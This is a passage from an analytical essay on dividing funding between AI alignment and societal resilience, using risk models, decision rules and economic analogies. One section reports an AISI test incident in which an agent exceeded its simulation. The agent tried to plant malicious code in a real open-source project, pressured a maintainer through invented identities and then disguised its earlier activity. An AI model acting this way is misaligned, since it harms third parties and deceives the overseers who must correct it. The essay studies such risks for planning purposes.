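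The most direct recent evidence on acceleration comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Better AI makes research more productive, research finds better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities around this loop exceeds one:

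return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so a one-point rise in the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

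Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

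The 9% is less safely below the threshold than it appears, because both figures are uncertain. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point. The paper also cites an estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold.

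Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists, describe the calibration as very loose in a note published by METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. An acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The Decoder's report on another METR study describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, but AI agents had contributed only a little of that speedup. The contest covers a narrow part of AI research, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

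None of these figures is an estimate of π. The 9% and 15% describe the strength of a feedback loop, and even a self-sustaining acceleration could be slow enough for society to keep up. The closest figures in Cunningham and colleagues' review come from a small forecasting exercise in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Using those numbers as π would give resilience 16% or 34% of the budget in our example. But a tripling might still leave time to respond, and a takeoff too fast for any response could come after 2029. The review also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but takeoff after that point could still be fast or slow.

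A fast takeoff may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics, than for messier work in the physical world. Cyber defence would then have a high π and pandemic protection a lower one. A planner shouldn't simply average the two values, because a misaligned system that could choose its method would attack where the defenders were furthest behind.

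## Can evidence tell us which form is right?

To measure how alignment and resilience interact, we would need to know how often catastrophe occurs with neither funded, with only alignment funded, with only resilience funded, and with both funded. The table gives each form's predictions in our example when each funded protection gets ten units, so funding both costs twenty.

| Probability of catastrophe (our example) | Neither | Alignment only | Resilience only | Both | Interaction |
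|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Series, independent | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.325 | −0.025 |
| Parallel, independent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | +0.025 |
| Weakest-link | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column shows the interaction, which is the number of points of risk that resilience removes without alignment spending minus the number it removes with it. In the series form, for example, these numbers are 20 and 22.5, so the interaction is negative. The interaction doesn't identify the form by itself, since it is zero in three of the five rows. To tell those three apart, we would also need the effect of each protection alone.

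If the parallel row were true, we would need to observe about 1,340 worlds under each condition, or some 5,400 in total, for the interaction to be twice its standard error. We have one world, and it has not had an existential catastrophe. Countries can't serve as separate trials, because a catastrophe that kills everyone has the same outcome in all of them. Spending on both protections has also grown as AI has become more capable, so even a long record would mostly let us compare "neither" with "both", and would mix the effect of the spending with the effect of more capable AI.

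### What a near-miss can show

Smaller incidents are more common, and they let us examine the stages separately. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered trying again under a new identity.

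The incident fits the parallel structure because an agent did something its operators had not authorised, and a defence outside the laboratory stopped it. The agent's misbehaviour did not cause the harm by itself, which is enough to reject a pure series model for this sort of harm. The incident doesn't show how often either protection fails.

On *p*, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates describe agents under test conditions, not the products people use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed access to the open internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although it misbehaved in others where it had what it needed. Nobody had told it to avoid social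 engineering, and AISI is unsure when it understood that its targets were real.

Estimating *q* is harder still. Suppose we generously count all 19 actions as attacks that the defences stopped. If they were independent, we could be 95% confident that the defences fail less than 15% of the time. If only the 10 runs were independent, that limit would be 26%. If the whole episode counts as one trial, the limit is 95%, which is too high to be useful. The last figure may be the most realistic, since AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

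A single successful defence is also weak evidence of what more money would buy. The refusal is one observation at the present level of resilience, but a planner needs to know the slope of *q*(*r*). AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. This suggests that a more capable agent might have succeeded, but it doesn't show whether another million pounds should pay for code reviewers, automatic checks or something else.

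Near-misses are a biased sample too, because people have to notice them. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff then searched all 122 runs. Few organisations could do the same for every agent they use, and an attack that nobody detects never gets recorded as a failure of the defences. The details of this case also come from AISI. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the government did not make the institute's staff available to comment, and AISI intends to arrange an independent review by METR.

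### Asking experts about the structure

Without data on catastrophes, planners will have to rely partly on expert judgement. "Are alignment and resilience complements?" is a poor question, because the answer depends on the outcome scale. Asking for σ is no better unless the expert knows what the formula combines. It is easier to ask about particular situations:

- If alignment were perfect, how likely would an AI catastrophe still be?
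- If alignment had failed, how likely is it that today's defences would stop the system? What if we had spent twice as much on them?
- If society's defences were certain to fail against a misaligned system, how much risk would better alignment remove?
- What would it cost to halve the probability of alignment failure, and what would it cost to halve it again? What are the answers for the defences?
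- Of the alignment failures that the next grant would prevent, how many would society have stopped anyway?
- If takeoff lasted a month, which existing defences would still work?

Answers to the first question are enough to tell some of the forms apart. Perfect alignment leaves no risk in the pure parallel model, but it leaves some in the series, additive and weakest-link models (0.5 in our example).

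The interviewer can also use these questions to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Suppose an expert puts the total risk at 14.5%, the risk with perfect alignment at 5%, and the probability of alignment failure at 20%. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misalignment is 0.855/0.95 = 0.90. Misalignment therefore causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, so the defences fail in half of the cases where alignment fails. If the expert separately says that the defences would fail 80% of the time, at least one answer needs to change, and the interviewer can ask which.

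Consistent answers may still be wrong. Experts on existential risk never find out whether their forecasts of the final outcome were right, so they can't learn from their errors as weather forecasters do. They also tend to know only one side of the problem. An alignment researcher may have good reasons for an estimate of *p*, and a hospital planner may have good reasons for an estimate of how well hospitals cope with a cyberattack, but the form depends on what happens when an AI system attacks those hospitals.

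Averaging experts' answers can produce a model that none of them believes. If half of a panel holds the parallel view in our table and half holds the series view, their interactions of +2.5 and −2.5 points average to zero. An analyst looking only at the average would conclude that the effects are additive. It is better to keep each expert's answers together, work out which form they imply, and report how many experts hold each view.

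### Lowering the probability of a loss, or its size

Economists have studied a similar pair of choices for more than fifty years. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Safer wiring is self-protection against fire, and a sprinkler system that limits the damage is self-insurance. Alignment resembles self-protection, and resilience resembles self-insurance when it reduces the harm that a misaligned system does.

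Their best-known results compare each of these with insurance bought from a company, not with each other. Ceci and Cretarola (2025) summarise the results in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*. When insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to reduce the size of losses, so insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. But they may do less to prevent losses, so insurance and self-protection can be complements. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls the second result surprising. It can arise, for example, when the insurer charges less to customers who do more to prevent losses.

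Later work found that both results depend on the assumptions. Ceci and Cretarola cite a study in which people judge risk using distorted probabilities and prevention never falls when insurance becomes more expensive. Bourgeon and Picard find that insurance and self-insurance can be complements when losses vary in size, self-insurance does little about the largest ones, and the insurer's markup is high. Nobody can buy insurance that pays out after human extinction, so neither result transfers directly to AI. But they are a reason not to assume that an interaction has the same sign in AI as in a field where the possible losses, or the people bearing them, are different.

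With no insurance available, the simplest objective is to minimise expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. This product has the same form as the parallel model, with the size of the loss in place of *q*.

Climate economists often assume a similar product for mitigation, which reduces warming, and adaptation, which reduces the harm that warming does. In *AD-DICE* (2009), de Bruin, Dellink and Tol let adaptation remove a chosen share of the gross damage from climate change, at a cost that rises with the share. The formula therefore makes each policy less valuable in money terms when the other is used more, because mitigation leaves less damage for adaptation to remove. The study estimated adaptation costs by fitting its model to the damages in an existing climate model, DICE, rather than by comparing places that had tried different combinations of the two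 policies. It found that adaptation reduces damage more than mitigation does in the early decades and less later, but this finding assumes the product.

### The same technology with a different objective

Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, asks how to combine self-protection and self-insurance when insurance is unavailable. A single loss may or may not occur, and the planner pays to reduce its probability, its size or both. Chong compares two ways to score the remaining risk. Value-at-Risk at a confidence level of 80% is the smallest amount that the loss has at least an 80% chance of not exceeding. Tail Value-at-Risk at the same level is the average loss over the worst 20% of cases. The planner minimises the cost of the measures plus the chosen score.

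In Chong's numerical example, the loss initially has a probability of 0.3 and a size of 1. The planner can lower the probability to 0.05 and the size to 0.2. Chong's formulas give the following best choices at four confidence levels.

| Confidence level | Value-at-Risk | Tail Value-at-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No action | No action |
| 70% | No action | Probability to 0.24 and size to 0.98 |
| 80% | Probability to 0.20 | Size to 0.93 |
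| 95% | Size to 0.93 | Size to 0.93 |

At 80% confidence, the two scores lead to opposite advice, even though the loss and the costs are the same. Under Value-at-Risk, the score drops to zero once the probability reaches 20%, however large the loss, so the planner lowers the probability to that point and stops. Under Tail Value-at-Risk, a loss with a probability of 30% accounts for all of the worst 20% of cases. Lowering its probability to 20% would not change the average over those cases, but any reduction in its size would lower the average.

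Chong proves that using both measures is never optimal under Value-at-Risk in this setting. The best choice is to do nothing, lower only the probability, or lower only the size. This holds whether doing more of one measure makes the other more expensive, because they compete for the same staff, or cheaper, because they share setup costs.

Under Tail Value-at-Risk, these cost interactions do matter. If *p* is the probability of the loss, *l* its size and α the confidence level, the score is *pl*/(1 − α) as long as *p* is no greater than 1 − α. A smaller loss then makes it less valuable to lower the probability, which makes the two measures more like substitutes, especially at higher confidence levels. Shared costs have the opposite effect. In Chong's example with shared costs, the two effects cancel at a confidence level of 60%, so the measures act as complements below that level and substitutes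 above it. At 70%, replacing competing costs with shared ones lowers the best loss size from 0.98 to 0.94 and hardly changes the best probability.

Equal marginal returns don't always identify the best plan here either. With a more complicated cost function, Chong finds three plans where a small change to either measure would not help. Two are equally good, one with more prevention and the other with more damage limitation. The third, halfway between them, is slightly worse.

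A government that promises to keep the probability of an AI disaster below a fixed limit has an objective close to Value-at-Risk, while one that tries to reduce the average harm in the worst scenarios is closer to Tail Value-at-Risk. The two could agree on every fact about alignment and resilience and still adopt different budgets, so budgets are poor evidence about the form. A funder that pays only for alignment may believe that resilience doesn't work, or may have found that alignment alone is the cheapest way to meet its limit.

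### Balance in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators have better data and still don't rely entirely on a risk formula. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers changes to a licensed plant. Under the guide, plants should keep a reasonable balance between preventing damage to the reactor core, preventing failure of the containment around it, and limiting the consequences of a release. The effort doesn't have to be equal. The guide's main reason for having several layers is uncertainty about how equipment and people will perform.

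The guide also uses numerical benchmarks of about one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operating a reactor and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000. If an operator calculates that core damage will happen only once in 100,000 years, the plant would meet the release benchmark even without containment, because such a release can't be more frequent than the core damage that causes it. The demand for balance would still rule out this plant, in case the calculation is wrong, for example because it leaves out a way for the core to fail.

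This policy is sensible, but it isn't evidence that alignment and resilience combine in any particular way. The regulator already knows that core damage and containment failure are stages of one accident, and it is responding to doubt about the probabilities. Even for nuclear power, the record of what happens after the first layer fails is short. Containment largely held at Three Mile Island in 1979 but leaked at three Fukushima reactors in 2011. The three Fukushima failures followed from the same tsunami, so they aren't independent trials.

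### An elasticity that depends on the specification

Economists have tried to estimate an elasticity of substitution inside AI companies, where some data exist. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study substitution between research computing power and researchers' labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If this σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits progress however many AI researchers a company can run, so software improvements alone are unlikely to cause an explosive acceleration. If it is above 1, such an acceleration is plausible. The value of this σ therefore also affects π, the chance that takeoff is too fast for resilience to help.

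The method uses the companies' own choices. If *K* is research computing power, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *v* is the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will choose

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*v*) + constant

When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company with a high σ switches strongly from researchers to computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. This estimate would make computing power and researchers good substitutes.

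They then redefine one input. Because a useful experiment may need more computing power as models grow, the second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, meaning experiments close in size to the largest models. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative elasticities. Both versions cover the same companies and years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive, so the same hiring decisions look like easy substitution in the first version and no substitution in the second.

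Neither estimate is secure. The authors had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second equation, so part of that version's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is automatic. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that matters for their question.

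More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reported that estimates still ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Models of AI-driven growth commonly use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, borrowed from studies of capital and labour in the wider economy. A modeller could borrow a σ for alignment and resilience in the same way, but would have even less reason to trust it, because Whitfill and Wu could at least observe prices, quantities and a product that companies keep improving.

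They plan to run randomised trials, so they would not have to infer σ from companies' choices. Researchers could do something similar for alignment and resilience on a small scale, by varying both the safety training of AI agents and the strength of the defences in a sealed simulated network, and recording how often attacks succeed. With failure rates like those in the parallel row of our example, they would need about 5,400 runs, 44 times as many as AISI carried out. Ordering some agents to attack would test the defences with fewer runs, but an agent following orders may behave differently from one pursuing its own aim. Such trials could measure the interaction only for agents that researchers can contain.

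## How should money be divided when the form is unknown?

A planner must set a budget before anyone can run such trials, so it helps to know how badly each allocation does if the model used to choose it is wrong. The table compares three ways of spending the ten units in our example under four models. The percentage in brackets is the relative regret, which is how much higher the risk is than with the best split under the same model.

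| Model (our example) | All alignment | Even split | All resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, straight-line | 0.050 (0%) | 0.056 (12.5%) | 0.050 (0%) |
| Parallel, diminishing-percentage | 0.050 (12.5%) | 0.044 (0%) | 0.050 (12.5%) |
| The same, with π = 0.5 | 0.075 (0%) | 0.089 (18.5%) | 0.125 (66.7%) |
| Series, diminishing-percentage | 0.550 (38.5%) | 0.422 (6.3%) | 0.400 (0.7%) |
| Largest regret | 38.5% | 18.5% | 66.7% |

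All three allocations have some regret in the series model because their risk is above the lowest possible value, about 0.397. The even split has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, which seems to support the common-sense advice to fund both alignment and resilience.

That support depends on which models are included. Without the series model, spending everything on alignment has the smallest maximum regret, at 12.5%, compared with 18.5% and 66.7% for the other two options. If we remove the fast-takeoff model (π = 0.5) instead, the even split and spending everything on resilience tie at 12.5%.

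Dominitz and Manski (2026) explain in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that a planner who considers too few possible models will wrongly rule out some actions, while one who considers too many will keep actions that should be ruled out. In our table, for example, spending everything on resilience never does better than spending everything on alignment in the three parallel models, and it does much worse in one of them. A planner who considered only those models would discard the all-resilience option, even though it is the best of the three allocations in the series model.

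There is good reason to question the series row, because *q* there covers failures of the defences that cause a catastrophe even if alignment holds, not failures to stop a misaligned system. Setting *q* to 0.5 in both cases gives a starting risk of 0.10 in the parallel models without fast takeoffs and 0.60 in the series model. A planner who thinks the total risk is about 10% can't accept the series model with those numbers. Starting values of 0.029 for *p* and 0.073 for *q* would keep the same ratio between the two probabilities and give a series risk of 0.10.

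### Averaging the models

One way to use all four models is to give each a probability and choose the split with the lowest average risk. Climate scientists similarly average forecasts from competing models. According to Dominitz and Manski, they often call a simple average "model democracy" and may call a weighted average "Bayesian model averaging".

With equal weights in our example, the average risk is 0.181 for all alignment, 0.153 for the even split and 0.156 for all resilience. If we allow any split, the best is 3.0 units for alignment and 7.0 for resilience. This split favours resilience because the series model's risks are so much larger than the other models' that a modest proportional change in them outweighs the changes in the rest. If we lower the series model's starting risk to 0.10, the best split becomes 7.0 for alignment and 3.0 for resilience.

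Averaging takes account of how plausible each model is and minimises the probability of catastrophe as the planner sees it, but the weights may be little better than guesses. Equal weights also favour the parallel structure, giving it a probability of 75%, because three of our four models are parallel. If the planner gave each of the two structures 50% instead, they would choose all resilience from the three allocations in the table rather than the even split.

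If the planner thinks the series and parallel structures are equally likely, and the response curves are the same in both, the expected risk is the average of the parallel risk, *pq*, and the series risk, *p* + *q* − *pq*. That average is (*p* + *q*)/2, so the planner should divide the money as the additive model recommends, even though neither structure is additive.

Averaging also assumes that one of the listed models is true. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study by Cogley and Sargent of why the US Federal Reserve was slow to fight inflation in the 1970s. The study treats the Fed as averaging over three models of the economy from 1960 onwards, but economists had not developed two of them by 1960. Cogley and Sargent therefore gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%.

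Dominitz and Manski would add a "none of the above" possibility and set limits on how well each action could do if none of the listed models were right. Suppose a planner gives this possibility a 10% probability and divides the remaining 90% equally among our four models. The even split is then still better than spending everything on resilience, unless all resilience would beat it by more than about 3 percentage points in the unknown model. The planner can't calculate the actual gap but can consider whether one that large is believable.

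### Minimising the largest regret

A planner who doesn't trust any set of weights can choose the split whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret or least worst regret. In our example, this rule gives 6.3 units to alignment and 3.7 to resilience, which keeps the risk at most 12% above the lowest possible in each of the four models.

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied the rule because officials in Great Britain used it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy years in advance. He shows that if every model's cost curve is convex, two extreme models determine the answer, and the rest have no effect unless one of them becomes more extreme. The straight-line parallel model isn't convex, but the other three are. With only those three, the fast-takeoff and series models fix the answer at 6.3 units for alignment,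 and adding a dozen moderate models wouldn't change it. The planner therefore has to be especially careful about the most extreme models on the list.

The rule also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the choice between the others, a property Zachary calls "dubious". Suppose we use only the fast-takeoff and series models, and a new regulation forbids giving alignment more than 7 units. The planner was going to give it 6.3, so the regulation shouldn't matter. But it raises the lowest permitted risk in the fast-takeoff model from 0.075 to 0.081. This reduces the regret in that model, so the recommended amount falls to 5.3.

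*The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects that the rule treats likely and unlikely scenarios alike, and calls the evidence for using it weak. If a planner has good reason to think the series model is improbable, ignoring that information seems hard to defend. Dominitz and Manski propose a compromise in which the planner multiplies each model's regret by a number from 0 to 1 for how fully the model belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one. If the other three models each get a 1, spending everything on alignment has a smaller worst-case weighted regret than the even split once the series model's number falls below 0.48.

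Researchers can also combine the two rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 model structures from the climate literature. It averages over uncertain parameters within each structure, where probabilities are easier to defend, and minimises the largest regret across structures. In our example, we would first average the three parallel models and then compare the result with the series model.

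| Rule (our example, alignment : resilience) | Series model as in the table above | Series model with a starting risk of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk, equal weights | 3.0 : 7.0 | 7.0 : 3.0 |
| Smallest worst regret, in percent | 6.3 : 3.7 | 6.6 : 3.4 |
| Smallest worst regret, in percentage points | 4.3 : 5.7 | 6.7 : 3.3 |
| Average within each structure, then smallest worst regret in percent | 5.3 : 4.7 | 5.5 : 4.5 |

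Whether the planner measures regret in points or in percent doesn't matter within a single known model, but it matters here because the planner has to compare losses across models. The starting risk of the series model barely affects regret in percent, which helps if the planner doesn't know that risk. But a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 then counts as equally serious as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, although the second adds ten times as much to the chance of catastrophe.

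The rule can also cover disagreements about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) applies it to a range of climate models and a range of discount rates, which determine how much weight future generations get. The analysis supports a fairly low rate of 2%. Planners who disagree about how bad a recoverable disaster is compared with extinction could try the same approach, but someone would still have to choose the range.

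### Interaction and hedging

A planner might fund both alignment and resilience because, in a model the planner believes, a mixture lowers the risk more than funding only one. The even split in the second row of the table is an example. A planner might also fund both as a hedge, accepting a worse result in the model that seems most likely in order to avoid a very bad result in another. The nuclear regulators' demand for balance is partly such a hedge. The two reasons can lead to the same budget, but only hedging depends on doubt about the model.

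Suppose a planner with ten units thinks the best-shot and weakest-link forms are equally likely. In our example, spending everything on alignment is best under the first form, and spending everything on resilience is best under the second. The smaller of *p* and *q* plus the larger is always *p* + *q*, so the average risk is again (*p* + *q*)/2. The best allocation is therefore the same as in the additive model, which is to split the money with diminishing-percentage curves and give everything to resilience with straight lines. The planner is equally unsure in both cases, so the split is due to diminishing returns rather than uncertainty about the form.

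This is why someone who only wants to minimise expected risk has no separate reason to hedge. They average the models into one and choose the split with the lowest risk, which may put all the money into alignment or all of it into resilience. With straight lines, minimax regret instead leads to an even split, and the risk is then 50% above the best possible whichever form is true. The average risk is 0.263, compared with 0.225 if everything goes to resilience, so hedging raises the average risk by about 3.8 percentage points.

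Whether uncertainty about the form justifies splitting the money is disputed. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, argues that a planner who doesn't know which of several treatments is best may want to give different treatments to people who appear identical. He shows that minimising the maximum regret leads to such a mixture in a large class of problems. Snowden accepts that risk aversion may have a place in choices about one's own life, but rejects it when the choice affects other people and argues for maximising their expected welfare.

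Snowden's view seems right if the planner has probabilities for the models and is willing to use them. Investors diversify partly because they prefer a steadier return to a slightly higher average one. But in our models the only outcome is whether a catastrophe happens, and making the estimates more similar across models doesn't make one less likely. A planner with no usable probabilities can't calculate the expected risk, but minimax regret at least gives that planner a consistent way to decide.

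Some people recommend an even split whenever uncertainty is very high. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post, summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal about investors who choose the portfolio with the best worst-case outcome. As their uncertainty about returns grows without limit, that portfolio approaches an even split. The post suggests that donors might do the same if they are about equally uncertain about each option and funding one doesn't change the returns on another.

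A reader asked why an even split is better than putting all the money into one option at random if the options are indistinguishable. The post's author replied that the result probably depends on risk aversion, since the measures in the original paper penalise variation. Alignment and resilience also fail the second condition in the parallel model, where work on one changes the value of the other. The result therefore gives little support to dividing the budget 50:50 between them.

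### Finding the point where the advice changes

A planner who can't estimate a quantity precisely may still be able to tell which side of a threshold it is on. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being good value for money. It requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option and report them alongside the results.

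HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* works through an imaginary project with benefits of £3,540,000 and running costs of £958,000. The project would stop being worthwhile if the initial investment rose above £2,582,000, which is 29% more than the expected £2,000,000. Officials can find this limit by setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the investment, or by trying numbers in a spreadsheet.

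The method works for our models too. In the parallel model with diminishing-percentage curves, the risk is 0.0444 + 0.0889π for the even split and 0.05 + 0.05π for all alignment. The two are equal when π is 1/7, or about 0.14. We calculated the other values in the table the same way.

| Uncertain quantity (our example) | Choice | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| π, in the parallel model | Even split below, all alignment above | 0.14 |
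| σ, in the CES formula with a weight of 0.6 on alignment | Even split below, all alignment above | 3.8 |
| Correlation between failures, in the parallel model | Even split below, all alignment above | 0.54, which is impossible |
| Probability of the series model, with the rest shared equally among the three parallel models | All alignment below the first value, all resilience above the second, even split between | 3.7% and 35% |

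To calculate the correlation, the planner has to use the overall probability that the defences fail as *q*, not the conditional probability. If all the money goes to alignment, the correlation can't exceed 0.33. If the correlation also doesn't depend on how the money is spent, no possible value makes spending it all on alignment better than splitting it evenly. The planner still needs to know the correlation to estimate the risk, but not to choose between these two budgets.

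The switching value of π, 0.14, is more troublesome because it lies between the two forecasts used earlier as rough stand-ins for π, 20% and 8%. Informed people could therefore disagree about which budget is better.

### When more research is worth its cost

Learning which model is true is valuable only if it might change how the planner divides the money. With equal weights on our four models, the best split without further information leaves an average risk of 0.151. If the planner could learn the true model before spending anything, the average would fall to 0.142. That reduction of 0.9 percentage points would justify spending up to about 1.5 of the ten units to learn which model is true.

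Nearly all of this value comes from the two extreme models. Learning only whether the series model was true would lower the average risk by 0.77 points. The reduction would be 0.76 points for the fast-takeoff model and just 0.13 for the parallel model with straight-line returns. A planner with these beliefs should therefore investigate the structure of the risk and the speed of takeoff before paying for a precise response curve. A cheap first step would be to ask experts how much risk would remain if alignment were perfect.

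Learning the true value of a quantity helps much less when the quantity is close to its switching value. Suppose π is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.20, and the planner is choosing only between the even split and all alignment. Learning which value is correct would lower the expected risk by 0.11 points, about as much as 0.3 units of extra spending. The gain is small because the two budgets are nearly equally good at either value, even though which one is better depends on π.

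These are upper limits, because real studies give uncertain answers and take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some laboratory leaders expect. A two-year study could give a good answer about which defences to build, but too late to build them.

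In our example, averaging recommends 3.0 units for alignment and 7.0 for resilience, while minimising the largest percentage regret recommends 6.3 and 3.7. Both rules give at least 3.0 units to alignment and 3.7 to resilience, so the planner can commit those 6.7 units now and wait for evidence before dividing the remaining 3.3. HM Treasury recommends designing this kind of flexibility into projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but notes that valuing it usually requires probabilities, which can make the analysis look more accurate than it is.

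### What a model's author should disclose

Readers can't judge a recommended split without knowing the choices that produced it. An author who compares several models should list them with their weights, and any recommendation should come with the following information:

- **Outcome scale.** The author should say which event counts as a catastrophe and, when comparing models, whether losses are in percentage points or proportions. In our example, that choice alone moves alignment's amount from 4.3 units to 6.3 under minimax regret.
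- **Event structure.** Readers need to know which failures must happen before a catastrophe does, how far those failures overlap, and whether *q* is conditional on alignment having failed.
- **Response curves.** The formula is less informative than the cost of the first, second and third halving of each probability. The author should also say whether spending on one protection affects the other's curve, and whether there is a level of risk that money can't reduce.
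- **Starting stocks.** The author should explain how the model measures existing protections and whether a change such as a fast takeoff weakens them as well as new spending.
- **Whose budget it is.** An author who recommends giving everything to alignment should say whether the advice is for one small donor, for many donors acting alike, or for the field's whole budget. Advice that suits one small donor may not suit many, because, as *Philanthropic diversification* points out, if everyone gives to the charity they think is best, their combined gifts may be large enough to run into diminishing returns.
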